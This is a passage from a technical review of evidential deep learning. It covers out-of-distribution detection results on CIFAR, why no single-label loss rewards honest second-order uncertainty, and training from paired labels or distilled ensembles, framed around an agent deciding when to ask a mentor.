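| Penalty on low energy for supplied unusual inputs | Pull towards the flat Dirichlet on the same inputs |

Vacuity is $K/S$, so the energy $-\log S$ equals the logarithm of the vacuity minus a constant, and the two always rank inputs in the same order. With ten classes and $\lambda=0.0001$, the evidential target for an ordinary input has a total concentration of 10,010 and an energy of −9.2, while the flat Dirichlet has an energy of −2.3.

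The match is approximate. The energy penalties vanish once an input is on the right side of its margin, whereas the evidential loss pulls the total for every ordinary input towards one particular value. Evidential networks trained without a supplied out-of-distribution set also have no counterpart to the last row, so any separation comes from how the network extrapolates or from its density model. The comparison explains how a network can detect unusual inputs well even though its score doesn't measure how many labels it has seen. Training sets a high total for one group of inputs and a low total, or none, for the other.

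To test whether the Dirichlet theory contributes anything further, Shen and colleagues replaced the divergence with a plain squared error between logarithms,

$$\sum_k(\log\alpha_k-\log t_k)^2,$$

where the target $t_k$ is $1+1/\lambda$ for the labelled class and 1 for the others. The networks detected unusual images about as well as before, and their uncertainty maps on synthetic two-dimensional data looked similar. The choice of objective therefore matters much less than the practice of training towards a large total.

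### Detection tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Shen and colleagues then found that detection improved each time they lowered $\lambda$, from 0.1 down to 0.0001, with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and four other datasets as unusual inputs. The energy-based reading predicts this, because with ten classes the energy gap between the two targets grows from 0.7 at $\lambda=0.1$ to 6.9 at $\lambda=0.0001$. A designer who tunes $\lambda$ for detection will therefore choose a small value, which makes the target epistemic score close to zero for every familiar input.

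They also compared methods with and without the two additions. The out-of-distribution datasets were house numbers, pictures of clothing, Tiny-ImageNet and corrupted copies of the ordinary test images. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged here over the four datasets, using mutual information and differential entropy as the epistemic scores.

| Method | CIFAR-10, mutual information | CIFAR-10, differential entropy | CIFAR-100, mutual information | CIFAR-100, differential entropy |
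|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer logarithmic loss, no addition | 94.3 | 94.1 | 70.6 | 67.9 |
| Squared error, no addition | 92.9 | 93.1 | 66.9 | 66.5 |
| Prior network (supplied unusual data) | 76.0 | 79.8 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| Posterior network (one density per class) | 91.8 | 92.7 | 67.3 | 70.4 |
| Natural posterior network (one density) | 20.0 | 63.0 | 48.7 | 54.6 |

Neither out-of-distribution training data nor a density model gave a clear gain. On CIFAR-10, the prior network did much worse than a network trained with the same kind of loss but without out-of-distribution data. On CIFAR-100, the first four methods scored close together, and the reported spread over five runs exceeds ten points for some datasets, so small differences mean little. Networks that learn to imitate an ensemble had higher average scores in the CIFAR-100 tests.

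The prior network for CIFAR-100 was trained with out-of-distribution data from Tiny-ImageNet, which was also one of the four test datasets. This was the most favourable case for the method, because the test inputs resembled the out-of-distribution data used in training. The network still detected them poorly, with an AUROC of 61.6% using mutual information, against 71.4% for a network trained with the outer logarithmic loss and no out-of-distribution images. Shen and colleagues report that the losses fluctuated considerably during training, which they attribute to a conflict between the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data.

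The architecture also affected the prior networks. Published results for the method had varied widely, and Shen and colleagues traced the disagreement to batch normalisation, a layer that rescales a network's internal values using statistics of the current batch of images. Detection improved when they removed it from two standard architectures. Their low figures for prior networks may therefore understate what the method can do, and the 98.5% that Malinin and Gales reported for house numbers is not necessarily an error. But large image networks commonly use batch normalisation, so a method that works better without it is harder to adopt.

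Shen and colleagues suspected that density estimation breaks down when there are many features. They trained a posterior network with only two features so that they could plot them. The density model gave high uncertainty in regions without training data, as intended, but the feature extractor had placed unusual images in the same region as ordinary ones, a problem called feature collapse. Because the experiment used only two dimensions, it is better evidence of a fault in the features than of a limit on density models in moderate dimension. It supports their broader conclusion that a density model on top of a classifier's features may fail to detect unusual inputs.

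On the synthetic two-dimensional data, by contrast, adding out-of-distribution training data or a density model did help. Networks with either addition could distinguish the region of the training data from the rest of the plane, while a network trained with the outer logarithmic loss alone could not. This is easier in two dimensions than with photographs, because a designer can cover the area around the data with examples and a feature extractor has much less information to discard.

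### Attacks and newer comparisons

An unusual input may also come from someone trying to mislead the network. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) tested Dirichlet-based networks, including prior, posterior and related evidential networks, against such attacks. It added attacks on the uncertainty estimate, which try to make a network confident about unusual inputs or uncertain about ordinary ones, whereas earlier attacks tried to change the predicted class. With standard training, the uncertainty estimates did not reliably indicate which predictions were correct or which images were adversarial.

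The study then added attacked or noisy images to the training data to make the networks more robust. Its negative result does not contradict the 2019 claim about prior networks, because that claim concerned networks with adversarial training. For an agent with a mentor, one attack would stop the agent from asking about a dangerous situation, and the other would flood the mentor with routine questions.

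Evidential networks have shown little advantage as out-of-distribution detectors in more recent work. The evidential network was among the worst methods in the ImageNet comparison by Hofman and colleagues, described earlier. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026), a single-author preprint, proposes a detector that measures how far an image's features lie from those of each class. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, the detector averaged an AUROC of 94.8% over three out-of-distribution datasets and beat every baseline, including an evidential network and an ensemble of five networks. The ensemble reached 88.3%.

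Part of this lead may come from out-of-distribution training data. Ray trained the last stage of the detector on 5,000 photographs of house numbers, and other photographs from the same collection formed one of the three test sets. The detector therefore depends on such data, as prior networks do, and its average score may overstate its performance. Adding a loss term that packs each class's features more tightly improved classification but lowered the average AUROC from 94.8% to 93.7%. This small drop is consistent with the problem that Shen and colleagues found in posterior networks, where features that help classification lose information about whether an input is unfamiliar.

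Gillis and Trappenberg likewise rate several methods that measure distances or densities in feature space as top-tier detectors, and these methods need only a single pass through one network. They offer the speed that made evidential networks attractive, without the Dirichlet output or its interpretation. If detection is the only goal, evidential networks now have to be justified by their results, which are mixed.

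### Ranking and magnitude

Defenders can accept most of these criticisms and reply that detecting unusual inputs and choosing examples to label only require ranking inputs by their uncertainty scores. Someone who can label 100 examples picks the 100 with the highest scores, whether the top score is 0.9 or 0.009.

In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) predict clicks on search results with a model that outputs a Beta distribution for the relevance of each result. They show that their training objective can reach its maximum with all the probability on a single point, as critics of evidential learning had found for other losses. They still use the method as a heuristic proxy, and add an entropy term to keep the distributions wide. In their experiments, the distributions reflected uncertainty on data the model had not seen. Shen and colleagues accept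 evidential networks as efficient detectors, but warn against relying on their uncertainty estimates to build dependable agents.

An agent that chooses between acting and asking a mentor has to weigh its uncertainty against the harm of a mistake, and ranking inputs by uncertainty does not give it a scale for doing so. Suppose a wrong action is 20 times as bad as asking a question, and the mentor always answers correctly. The agent should then ask whenever its chance of error exceeds 5%. Vacuity, its square and the energy all rank inputs identically, so the ranking alone does not determine which value of each corresponds to a 5% chance of error.

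Designers often set a cutoff from data instead, for example by choosing the value that only 5% of ordinary test images exceed. This fixes how often the agent asks about familiar inputs, but the quality of its decisions also depends on how common unusual inputs are. Assume that the cutoff catches 80% of unusual inputs and that the agent handles 10,000 inputs in a day:

| Unusual inputs that day | Unusual inputs referred to the mentor | Ordinary inputs referred to the mentor | Unusual inputs the agent handles alone |
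|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | about 500 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 450 | 200 |

The AUROC is the same on both days because it does not depend on the proportion of unusual inputs. On the first day almost all the questions are unnecessary, and on the second the agent acts without asking in 200 unfamiliar situations. Whether either outcome is acceptable depends on how serious a mistake would be and how often the agent errs on unusual inputs. The designer cannot measure that error rate on the ordinary test images used to set the cutoff.

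A fixed question budget avoids the need for a cutoff. If the mentor can answer 500 questions a day, the agent can collect its inputs and refer the 500 with the highest scores. This works only when decisions can wait until the end of the day. An agent that must act on each input as it arrives has to decide from that input's score alone.

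## Why no loss on observed labels rewards an honest second-order report

An agent that must decide from one input's score alone needs that score to reflect how much it knows. None of the losses described so far achieves this, but each has its own faults, so a better loss might still exist. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) concludes that no loss comparing a second-order distribution with an observed label seems to give a learner the incentive to report its uncertainty honestly. Some of the paper's theorems fail as stated, but a shorter argument establishes this central claim.

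### How ordinary losses reward honesty

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that a photograph shows a cat and has to announce a probability before seeing the label. Under the logarithmic loss, announcing 70% has an expected loss of 0.611 nats, compared with 0.765 for announcing 90% and 0.693 for announcing 50%. The expected Brier score, which is the squared error summed over the classes, is 0.42 for the honest report and 0.50 for either of the others.

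In general, let $p$ be the forecaster's belief and $r$ the report. The expected loss exceeds that of the honest report by

$$\underbrace{\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{r_k}}_{\text{logarithmic loss}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\underbrace{\sum_k (p_k-r_k)^2}_{\text{Brier score}},$$

and both expressions are zero only when $r=p$. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) presents the situation as a game against Nature. A rule is proper if no report has a lower expected penalty than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher one. The difference matters here. As *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out, a rule that pays nothing whatever happens is proper in the weaker sense. It gives the forecaster no reason to lie and no reason to tell the truth.

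### Two beliefs with the same average

Bengs and colleagues carry the definition up one level. The learner now holds a belief $Q$ about the label probabilities $\theta$ and reports a second-order distribution $R$, which may or may not equal $Q$. The loss $\ell(R,y)$ depends on the report and the observed label. To find the expected loss, the learner imagines drawing $\theta$ from $Q$ and then a label from $\theta$:

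$$S(R,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\Big[\sum_k\theta_k\,\ell(R,k)\Big]=\sum_k\bar\theta_k\,\ell(R,k),\qquad \bar\theta=\mathbb{E}_Q[\theta].$$

The rule is proper if $S(R,Q)\ge S(Q,Q)$ for all $R$ and $Q$, and strictly proper if equality holds only for $R=Q$. A photograph has one fixed set of label probabilities, so it has no true second-order distribution, as Bengs and colleagues acknowledge. $Q$ instead represents the learner's belief, and the definition favors the loss by assuming that this belief is right.

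The second equality in the formula rules out a strictly proper rule. Given the label, the loss does not depend on $\theta$, so the belief affects the expected loss only through its average $\bar\theta$. A learner who is sure that a coin is fair and a learner with no idea of its bias both have an average of 50%. Under any loss of this kind, both expect the same loss from any given report.

The table shows this for three of the losses discussed earlier. Each entry is the expected loss in nats for any learner whose average prediction is 50%.

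| Report | Inner logarithmic loss | Outer logarithmic loss | Outer logarithmic loss with full penalty, $\lambda=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1), no idea of the bias | 0.693 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Beta(6,6) | 0.693 | 0.737 | 0.793 |
| Beta(50,50) | 0.693 | 0.698 | 0.856 |
| Point mass at one half | 0.693 | 0.693 | infinite |

Under the inner loss, both learners are indifferent between the four reports. Under the outer loss, both do best by claiming certainty, and with the penalty added, both do best by reporting Beta(6,6). The mutual information of Beta(6,6) is just over 0.05 bits. If an agent asks its mentor whenever the mutual information exceeds that threshold, the learner who knows the coin is fair would ask, and so would the one who knows nothing.

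To prove the general claim, suppose that a strictly proper rule exists, and take two different beliefs $Q$ and $Q'$ with the same average. Strict propriety requires $S(Q,Q)<S(Q',Q)$ for a learner who believes $Q$, and $S(Q',Q')<S(Q,Q')$ for a learner who believes $Q'$. Because the beliefs have the same average, both learners expect the same loss from any given report. The second inequality is therefore equivalent to $S(Q',Q)<S(Q,Q)$, which contradicts the first. The proof works for any number of classes and assumes nothing about the shape of the loss.

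If the rule is proper but not strictly proper, the same reasoning gives

$$S(Q,Q)\le S(Q',Q)=S(Q',Q')\le S(Q,Q')=S(Q,Q),$$

so all these quantities are equal. A proper rule therefore makes every report with the right average equally good in expectation. A loss that does prefer one spread to another, among reports with the same average, must penalise some learner for being honest.

The argument also holds for numerical targets, with the averaged predictive distribution in place of $\bar\theta$. Suppose one learner is sure that distance readings have a mean of 5 metres and Gaussian noise of variance 2. Another is sure that the Gaussian noise has variance 1 but is unsure of the mean, with a Gaussian belief of variance 1 around 5 metres. Both predict the next reading with the same Gaussian of variance 2, so no loss on a single reading can reward both for reporting what they believe. More training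 examples don't help if the loss scores each label separately, because the expected value of each term still depends on a learner's beliefs only through the averaged predictive distribution.

### Cases where one observation is enough

Economists and computer scientists had already met this problem in work on combining forecasts. *Elicitation for Aggregation* (Frongillo, Chen and Kash, 2014) gives the example of someone who asks two people about the chance of rain. Bob says 80% after studying radar images for a day, and Carol says 10% after glancing out of the window. To combine their answers sensibly, the questioner needs to know how much evidence each is based on, and wants a payment scheme that reveals it.

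Their first lemma shows that if a scheme can use only one observed outcome, it can elicit only information determined by a person's prediction for that outcome. A scheme that appears to elicit more succeeds only when the questioner could have worked out the rest from the prediction. The lemma applies to every loss on a single label, and it predates the work on evidential networks.

Their second result identifies the cases where one observation is enough, which are those where the prediction determines the amount of evidence. Some families of beliefs have this property. For example, suppose everyone knows the noise variance is 1 and starts from a Gaussian belief about the mean with variance 1. After $n$ measurements the predictive variance is $1+1/(n+1)$, so an honest predictive variance of 1.5 means one measurement and 1.1 means nine. The Poisson model for counts also has this property. Yes-or-no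 events do not, because a prediction of 50% can follow from no coin tosses or from 98. For those, Frongillo and colleagues require a second independent observation of the same event.

These positive cases are consistent with the impossibility proof because the proof needs two beliefs with the same predictive distribution, and the restricted families contain no such pair. But they depend on the assumed family being correct. If the true noise variance were 1.5 and the questioner assumed 1, someone who had taken thousands of measurements would appear to have taken only one.

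### What the published theorems establish

Bengs and colleagues do not use the same-average argument. They try to rule out proper rules as well as strictly proper ones, under conditions that they regard as reasonable for a loss. Their Theorem 5.1 concerns classification and states that no loss is proper if it meets either of two conditions:

- **Condition (i).** The loss is almost continuous in the report. For every label, one report has a lower loss than another exactly when its average prediction gives that label a higher probability.
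- **Condition (ii).** For some label $y$ there are reports $R$ and $R'$ such that $R'$ has the lower loss on $y$ although its average gives $y$ a lower probability, and
$$\sum_{k\ne y}\big[\ell(R',k)-\ell(R',y)\big]\le\sum_{k\ne y}\big[\ell(R,k)-\ell(R,y)\big].$$

They say condition (i) generalises evidential losses with too little regularisation and condition (ii) generalises those with too much. They interpret the inequality to mean that the loss should not penalise mistakes about one class much more heavily than mistakes about another.

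The theorem is false under condition (i). With two classes, the Brier score of the average prediction is a counterexample. If the average gives the observed label probability $q$, the loss is $2(1-q)^2$, which is continuous and falls exactly when $q$ rises, so the condition holds. Yet the loss is proper, because any reported distribution with the right average minimises the expected loss. The log loss of the average prediction is a counterexample for any number of classes if the loss may be infinite, as the paper's definitions allow.

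The mistake is in how the proof's belief is chosen. The proof compares a learner's honest report with the report that class 1 is impossible, and it requires a belief whose average probability for class 1, $q$, is below a certain bound. It assumes that a small enough $q$ will do, but the bound depends on the same belief. For the Brier score the bound is $q/2$, so no positive $q$ is below it. The condition and this step of the proof are the same in the January 2023 preprint and in the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning. This error is separate from the one about entropy that Shen and colleagues found in the 2022 paper.

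Condition (i) also covers fewer losses than Bengs and colleagues suggest. Under it, two reports with the same average must have the same loss, so it applies only to losses that don't depend on the spread. This excludes the outer logarithmic loss without a penalty.

Condition (ii) does rule out proper losses when there are two classes. The inequality then implies that $R'$ has a lower loss than $R$ whichever label occurs, so a learner who believes $R$ does better by reporting $R'$. The penalised outer loss in the table is an example. After 50 heads and 48 tails, a learner who started from a flat belief holds Beta(51,49). The loss for reporting this belief is 0.836 if the next toss is heads and 0.877 if it is tails, while the loss for reporting Beta(6,6) is 0.793 either way.

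With three classes the theorem fails again, because the inequality gives the other classes equal weight, while the learner may think some of them much more likely than others. The Brier score of the average prediction is a counterexample. Let $R$ have the average (0.5, 0.5, 0) and $R'$ the average (0.49, 0.255, 0.255), and let the label be the first class. The loss is 0.50 for $R$ and 0.39 for $R'$, so $R'$ does better even though it gives the label less probability. The two sums in the inequality are 0.94 for $R'$ and 1.00 for $R$, so the condition holds, but the loss is proper.

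Theorem 5.2 is the counterpart for regression. Its first condition requires the loss to be almost continuous and to be lower exactly when the predicted mean is closer to the observed number. The squared error of the predicted mean meets this condition and is proper, so this half of the theorem fails for the same reason. The second condition requires that, when a learner is certain of one distribution $\tilde p$ with mean $\mu$, some other report has a lower loss for almost every outcome near $\mu$ and a lower average loss over the outcomes further away. Such a learner does better by misreporting, so the loss is not proper and this half of the theorem is correct.

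According to Proposition 5.3, the deep evidential regression loss meets this second condition. The reason is its penalty on evidence, $\lambda|y-\gamma|(2\nu+\alpha)$. A learner that is certain of the mean should report an infinite $\nu$. That makes the penalty infinite unless the measurement exactly equals the prediction, so any finite $\nu$, which reports some doubt, gives a lower loss.

Milder beliefs have the same problem, because a learner can lower the penalty by reporting an equivalent split with a smaller $\nu$. Without the penalty, the loss is proper, but it is the same for all equivalent splits.

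The published version adds that the results "do not completely exclude existence". For strictly proper rules this is too cautious, since the same-average argument excludes all of them. The same conclusion follows from another theorem in Bengs and colleagues' paper, by which a strictly proper rule requires the honest learner's expected loss, $S(Q,Q)$, to be strictly concave. The loss at a mixture of two beliefs must then be higher than the weighted average of the losses at those beliefs. But if the two beliefs have the same average, every mixture has that average too, so the honest loss would be constant. For rules that are merely proper, the paper claims too much, because such rules do exist and their expected loss is the same whatever the spread.

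### Checking a reported spread against labels

Even if labels cannot train the spread, they might still be used to check it afterwards. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes such a check for two classes, called epistemic calibration. It groups inputs by the whole second-order distribution the model reports and requires the label frequency in each group to match that distribution's average. Ordinary calibration groups inputs by the average alone.

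The stricter grouping can find real faults. Suppose a model gives each of a thousand photographs an average probability of 70% of showing a cat, with a narrow distribution for half of them and a wide one for the rest. If 80% of the first half and 60% of the second are cats, the model passes the ordinary test but fails the stricter one, because the spread carries information that the average should have included.

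Hoarau proves that for a model that passes, the spread carries no information about the label beyond what the average already gives. He also restates the criterion as a match between the reported variance and the expected squared error of the candidate predictions $\theta$ around the true frequency $f$ in the group. But that squared error splits into

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\theta)^2\big]=\operatorname{Var}(\theta)+(f-\bar\theta)^2,$$

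so it equals the variance whenever the average is right, however large or small the variance is. For a fair coin, a model that always reports Beta(1,1) passes, and so does one that always reports Beta(500,500). The check can expose a model whose averages are wrong in some groups, but it cannot tell an agent's designer whether the reported ignorance has the right size.

### Whether a prior is necessary

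Bengs and colleagues say the difficulty arises because the loss compares a distribution over probabilities directly with a single label, skipping the probabilities in between. A loss could reward an honest report only if the learner observed probabilities drawn from the second-order distribution, and such data cannot exist because each input has one fixed label distribution. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty "is necessarily Bayesian and requires a prior", which influences how much uncertainty the learner reports.

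The prior's influence can change an agent's behaviour. After five heads and five tails, a flat prior gives a Beta(6,6) posterior, with mutual information of 0.058 bits. A Beta(10,10) prior gives Beta(15,15), with 0.024 bits. If each agent asks its mentor when mutual information exceeds 0.05 bits, the first asks and the second does not, although both have seen the same tosses. More tosses would remove the difference, but an agent that has to act early cannot wait for them.

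The conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. Labels scored one at a time cannot determine the spread, so it must come from somewhere else. That could be a prior, but it could also be the reference distribution of Jürgens and colleagues, who include Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman. This distribution requires no explicit prior over the label probabilities, although the choice of network and training method affects it much as a prior would.

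In the heuristic approach of Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis, the spread comes from the entropy term and early stopping. The entropy term makes their click model spread probability over parameter values that explain the clicks about equally well, so the width of the distribution depends partly on the term's strength and on when training stops.

### The dispute over scope

Shen and colleagues, otherwise critical of evidential networks, call the negative result "of rather limited applicability". They point out that it assumes a loss computed from a label and averaged over the labels that the second-order distribution would produce, whereas most evidential methods minimise a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's distribution and a target distribution. If the target is reasonable and the divergence is computable, the network can learn the right spread.

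This objection fails for the classical methods because of an equivalence that Shen and colleagues themselves prove. Those methods use a sharp Dirichlet target that depends only on the label and $\lambda$. The divergence from this target is therefore a function of the network's report and one label, which is the kind of loss that Bengs and colleagues study. For the coin at $\lambda=0.1$, the targets are Beta(11,1) and Beta(1,11), and the report with the lowest average divergence from them is again Beta(6,6), whatever the learner believes about the bias.

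The objection is correct for methods that train one network to imitate the predictions of many others. There the target is a spread of probabilities instead of a single label. Two targets with the same average but different spreads give different losses for the same report, so the same-average argument does not apply. The divergence rewards the network for copying the target's spread, so the quality of its uncertainty estimate depends on how the designer produced the target.

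## Training on repeated labels or on many models instead

No loss computed from one label per input can reward a network for reporting its spread accurately, so the network needs more information to learn from. One option is to collect several labels for the same input. Another is to train many models, use the differences between their predictions as the spread, and train a single network to reproduce it.

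### Two labels for the same input

Two tosses of a fair coin agree half the time. If every bias is equally likely, two tosses of the same coin agree two thirds of the time, because a biased coin tends to repeat itself. For any belief about a coin whose average is 50%,

$$P(\text{the two tosses agree})=\tfrac12+2\operatorname{Var}(\theta),$$

so a pair of tosses carries information about the spread that a single toss lacks. The ordinary logarithmic loss, applied to the pair, then rewards honesty. The table gives the expected loss in nats for two learners who both predict 50% for a single toss.

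| Learner's belief | Reports a fair coin | Reports a completely unknown bias |
|---|---|---|
| Sure that the coin is fair | 1.386 | 1.445 |
| No idea of the bias | 1.386 | 1.330 |

Each learner does best by reporting the truth. On a single toss, both would expect a loss of 0.693 from either report.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, build a training method on this fact. They collect two independent labels per input and train a network to predict the pair with the usual cross-entropy loss. The network gives a probability $p(y\mid x)$ that the first label is $y$, and a probability $p(y\mid y,x)$ that the second label is $y$ once the first has turned out to be $y$. The title refers to students in an exam, where someone who already knows the answer gains nothing by looking at a neighbour's paper. The epistemic score measures how much the network gains:

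$$V(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)\,\big[\,p(y\mid y,x)-p(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

For the fair coin this is $\tfrac12(\tfrac12-\tfrac12)=0$. For the coin of unknown bias it is $\tfrac12(\tfrac23-\tfrac12)=\tfrac1{12}$, which is the variance of the flat belief.

For a photograph classifier with calibrated pair predictions, the score also measures how much the true probability of a label varies among photographs that the network cannot tell apart. Let $p$ be the true probability of label $y$ for a photograph in such a group. The chance that two independent labels for the same photograph are both $y$ is the average of $p^2$ over the group, and subtracting the square of the average of $p$ leaves the variance of $p$. Johnson and colleagues prove that a network has calibrated pair predictions exactly when it gives the correct average and covariance of the true probabilities within each group. They call this second-order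 calibration, and it requires no assumption about how the world generates the labels.

Under this condition, the average score equals the average squared gap between the predicted and the true probability. Suppose the network predicts 50% heads for many coins and gives each a score of at most 0.0001. Then at least 95% of those coins have a true probability within $\sqrt{0.0001/0.05}$, or about 4.5 percentage points, of 50%. The guarantee applies to the coins as a group, so any particular coin may fall outside the range.

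Real networks are only roughly calibrated, so Johnson and colleagues add a correction for yes-or-no labels that uses a held-out set of pairs. The two labels in a pair are independent given the input, so the product of their prediction errors, $(y_1-\hat p)(y_2-\hat p)$, has an expected value of $(p-\hat p)^2$. Comparing these products with the reported scores gives a factor by which to enlarge the scores, and the resulting ranges are valid no matter how poor the original network was.

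Pairs also help with numerical targets. Johnson and colleagues point to earlier work that trains a network to predict the squared difference between two readings, which is on average twice the noise variance. For the learners discussed earlier, who predict the next distance reading with a variance of 2, the expected squared difference is 4 if all of that variance is noise, and 2 if half of it is doubt about the mean.

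### Tests of paired training

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by at least 50 people. The networks had to predict the fraction of people who chose each label, which was treated as the true probability. They trained first on a larger set with three labels per image, then on half of CIFAR-10H, and were tested on the other half. In a harder version, the experimenters added extra classes and scrambled the centre of each image. The table compares each method's estimated epistemic variance with its actual squared error, summed over classes and averaged over eight training runs.

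| Method | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Reported, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Gaussian-process output layer | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Pairs, standard network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs, Gaussian-process output layer | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

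Only the networks trained on pairs of labels estimated a variance close to their error in both versions. The other methods trained on the same labels, but with the two labels for each image entered as separate examples. The evidential network was also less accurate than the others, at 88.5% against 93% to 95%, and its estimated variance was about an eighth of its error.

The method extends to text, where the designer may want to know whether a competent speaker would never produce a given sentence. To detect such sentences, Johnson and colleagues use the ratio $C=p(y\mid x)/p(y\mid y,x)$, which is 1 when seeing the answer $y$ once does not change the probability the network gives it. If the network is calibrated, the share of answers with a true probability of zero is at most the average of $1-C$.

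Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on true statements about the digits of π. For the 2,506th digit, which the model had not learned, $C$ was 0.53 for the statement that the digit is even and 0.09 for the statement that it is spelled S-E-V-E-N. The bound usually held in tests on the first 3,000 digits. However, some malformed sentences had a $C$ of around 10,000, which is impossible for a calibrated network, so the researchers recommend rejecting answers whose $C$ is far from 1 in either direction.

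Their last experiment is the closest to an agent with a mentor. Experts who know which part of a frozen lake is unsafe show how to reach a goal. A network learns to imitate them from pairs of demonstrations with the same unsafe patch, but it is given the patch's location only half the time, so imitating the experts directly would sometimes lead it across the unsafe ice. When the location is hidden, seeing a route in one demonstration is evidence that the route is safe, which makes it more likely in the second demonstration and lowers $C$. Under a rule that $C$ must be within 0.05 of 1, the network crossed the lake when it had the location and went around when it did not.

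Uncertainty about a hidden patch is like uncertainty about a house whose location only the mentor can see. It is aleatoric given the network's inputs, but the pair method counts it as epistemic because the experts have information that the network lacks. Counting it as epistemic suits an agent that can ask for help.

### Higher-order calibration

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea from two labels to any number $k$ and from a variance to a whole second-order distribution. In its example, a model is shown a group of X-rays and predicts for each one a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. One opinion per scan can't show whether all the scans are ambiguous or half clearly show a need for a cast and the rest clearly do not. If two independent doctors label each scan, they will give the four possible pairs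 of answers equally often in the first case and always agree in the second.

A model is higher-order calibrated if, for every group of inputs that receive the same output, the distribution it reports matches the spread of true label probabilities in the group. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that such a model's aleatoric score equals the average true noise in the group. Its epistemic score, the mutual information, equals the average divergence of the true distributions from their mean.

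"Epistemic" here refers to the differences between inputs that the model fails to distinguish. If the groups stay fixed, more labels make the score more accurate but not smaller. It falls only when the model learns to tell apart scans it had grouped together. The guarantee is only that the score is right on average, so a model that put every scan into a single group could be perfectly higher-order calibrated and still be useless, because it would report the same uncertainty for every patient.

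Ahdritz and colleagues give two procedures. The first trains a network to predict sets of $k$ labels, as Johnson and colleagues do for pairs. The second keeps an ordinary classifier, groups inputs by its predictions, and collects $k$ labels for a sample of inputs from each group. The label frequencies of the sampled inputs together form the second-order distribution reported for the whole group. The second procedure needs repeated labels only for a calibration set.

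The number of labels needed per input depends on the measure of noise. With two classes, two labels disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one class. Doubling that rate gives the Brier entropy, $4p(1-p)$, so two labels per input are enough. Shannon entropy requires more. A uniform belief over $p$ has the same mean and variance as a belief split equally between 21.1% and 78.9%, so both predict the same distribution of label pairs, but their mutual information is 0.279 and 0.256 bits respectively. With $K$ classes, even a model that predicts sets of $k$ labels perfectly can report a spread that differs from the true one by as much as $K/(2\sqrt k)$. For two classes and 100 labels per input, that is an average error of 5 percentage points in the probability.

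They tested the second procedure on CIFAR-10H, using half of the images for calibration and half for testing, with 100 groups defined by the most likely class and its probability. The error in the aleatoric score fell as the number of labels per image increased, with a clear benefit from using more than two. The images with the most epistemic uncertainty relative to noise mostly showed objects at odd angles or in tight close-ups, which people identified easily. Those with the most noise were mainly poor or ambiguous pictures.

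The experiment is encouraging, but it used far fewer images than the theorem requires. For ten classes, the proof requires about 8,200 images per group to reproduce the distribution of label pairs to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, and about 12.8 million for sets of ten labels. The experiment had 5,000 calibration images in 100 groups, or 50 per group on average. The theorem's requirements cover the worst case, so smaller samples can work, but the designer then has to rely on testing instead of the theorem's guarantee.

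### The cost of repeated labels

Several people can label the same photograph, and a large model can answer the same question many times to train a smaller one. But a patient's outcome occurs only once. Ahdritz and colleagues regard this as a limit of the task, because one label per case is not enough to tell whether a group contains ambiguous cases or a mixture of clear cases with different labels.

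The labels also have to be independent. If a single mentor answers each question twice and repeats the first answer, the two labels always agree. The pair method would then count all the uncertainty, including noise, as ignorance, and the agent would keep asking questions that no answer can settle. Using different people avoids this but changes what counts as noise. In CIFAR-10H, the object in each photograph has a definite class, and the aleatoric uncertainty is the disagreement among the people who labelled it.

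### Compressing many models into one network

Where labels are single, the spread can come from a set of models. Shen and colleagues trace the faults of evidential networks to their reliance on one setting of the weights, which leaves no room for doubt about the model itself. They recommend training or generating $M$ models first, recording the predictions $\theta^{(1)}(x),\dots,\theta^{(M)}(x)$ for each input, and fitting a single Dirichlet network to all of them with the loss

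$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log \mathrm{Dir}\big(\theta^{(j)}(x)\,\big|\,\alpha(x)\big).$$

The loss is low when the network's Dirichlet gives high density to the models' predictions, so the best Dirichlet is narrow when the models agree and wide when they disagree. After training, the designer can discard the models and make predictions with a single pass through the network, as in ordinary evidential learning.

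The methods differ in how they produce the models. Ensemble distribution distillation uses networks with different random starting weights and training orders. Self-distillation applies random dropout to a single network, which avoids training several. Shen and colleagues' bootstrap distillation trains each model on a different random subset of the training data to imitate the reference distribution, which describes how predictions vary across fresh samples.

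They describe drawing the subsets without replacement, so the size of the subsets matters. Suppose the data are $N$ tosses of a coin and each model's estimate is the frequency of heads in its subset. When the subsets contain half of the tosses, the standard deviation of these estimates is the same as it would be across fresh samples of $N$ tosses. When they contain 90% of the tosses, it is a third as large. The choice of subset size therefore scales the epistemic uncertainty, but unlike the evidential weight $\lambda$, it does not stop that uncertainty from shrinking as the data grow.

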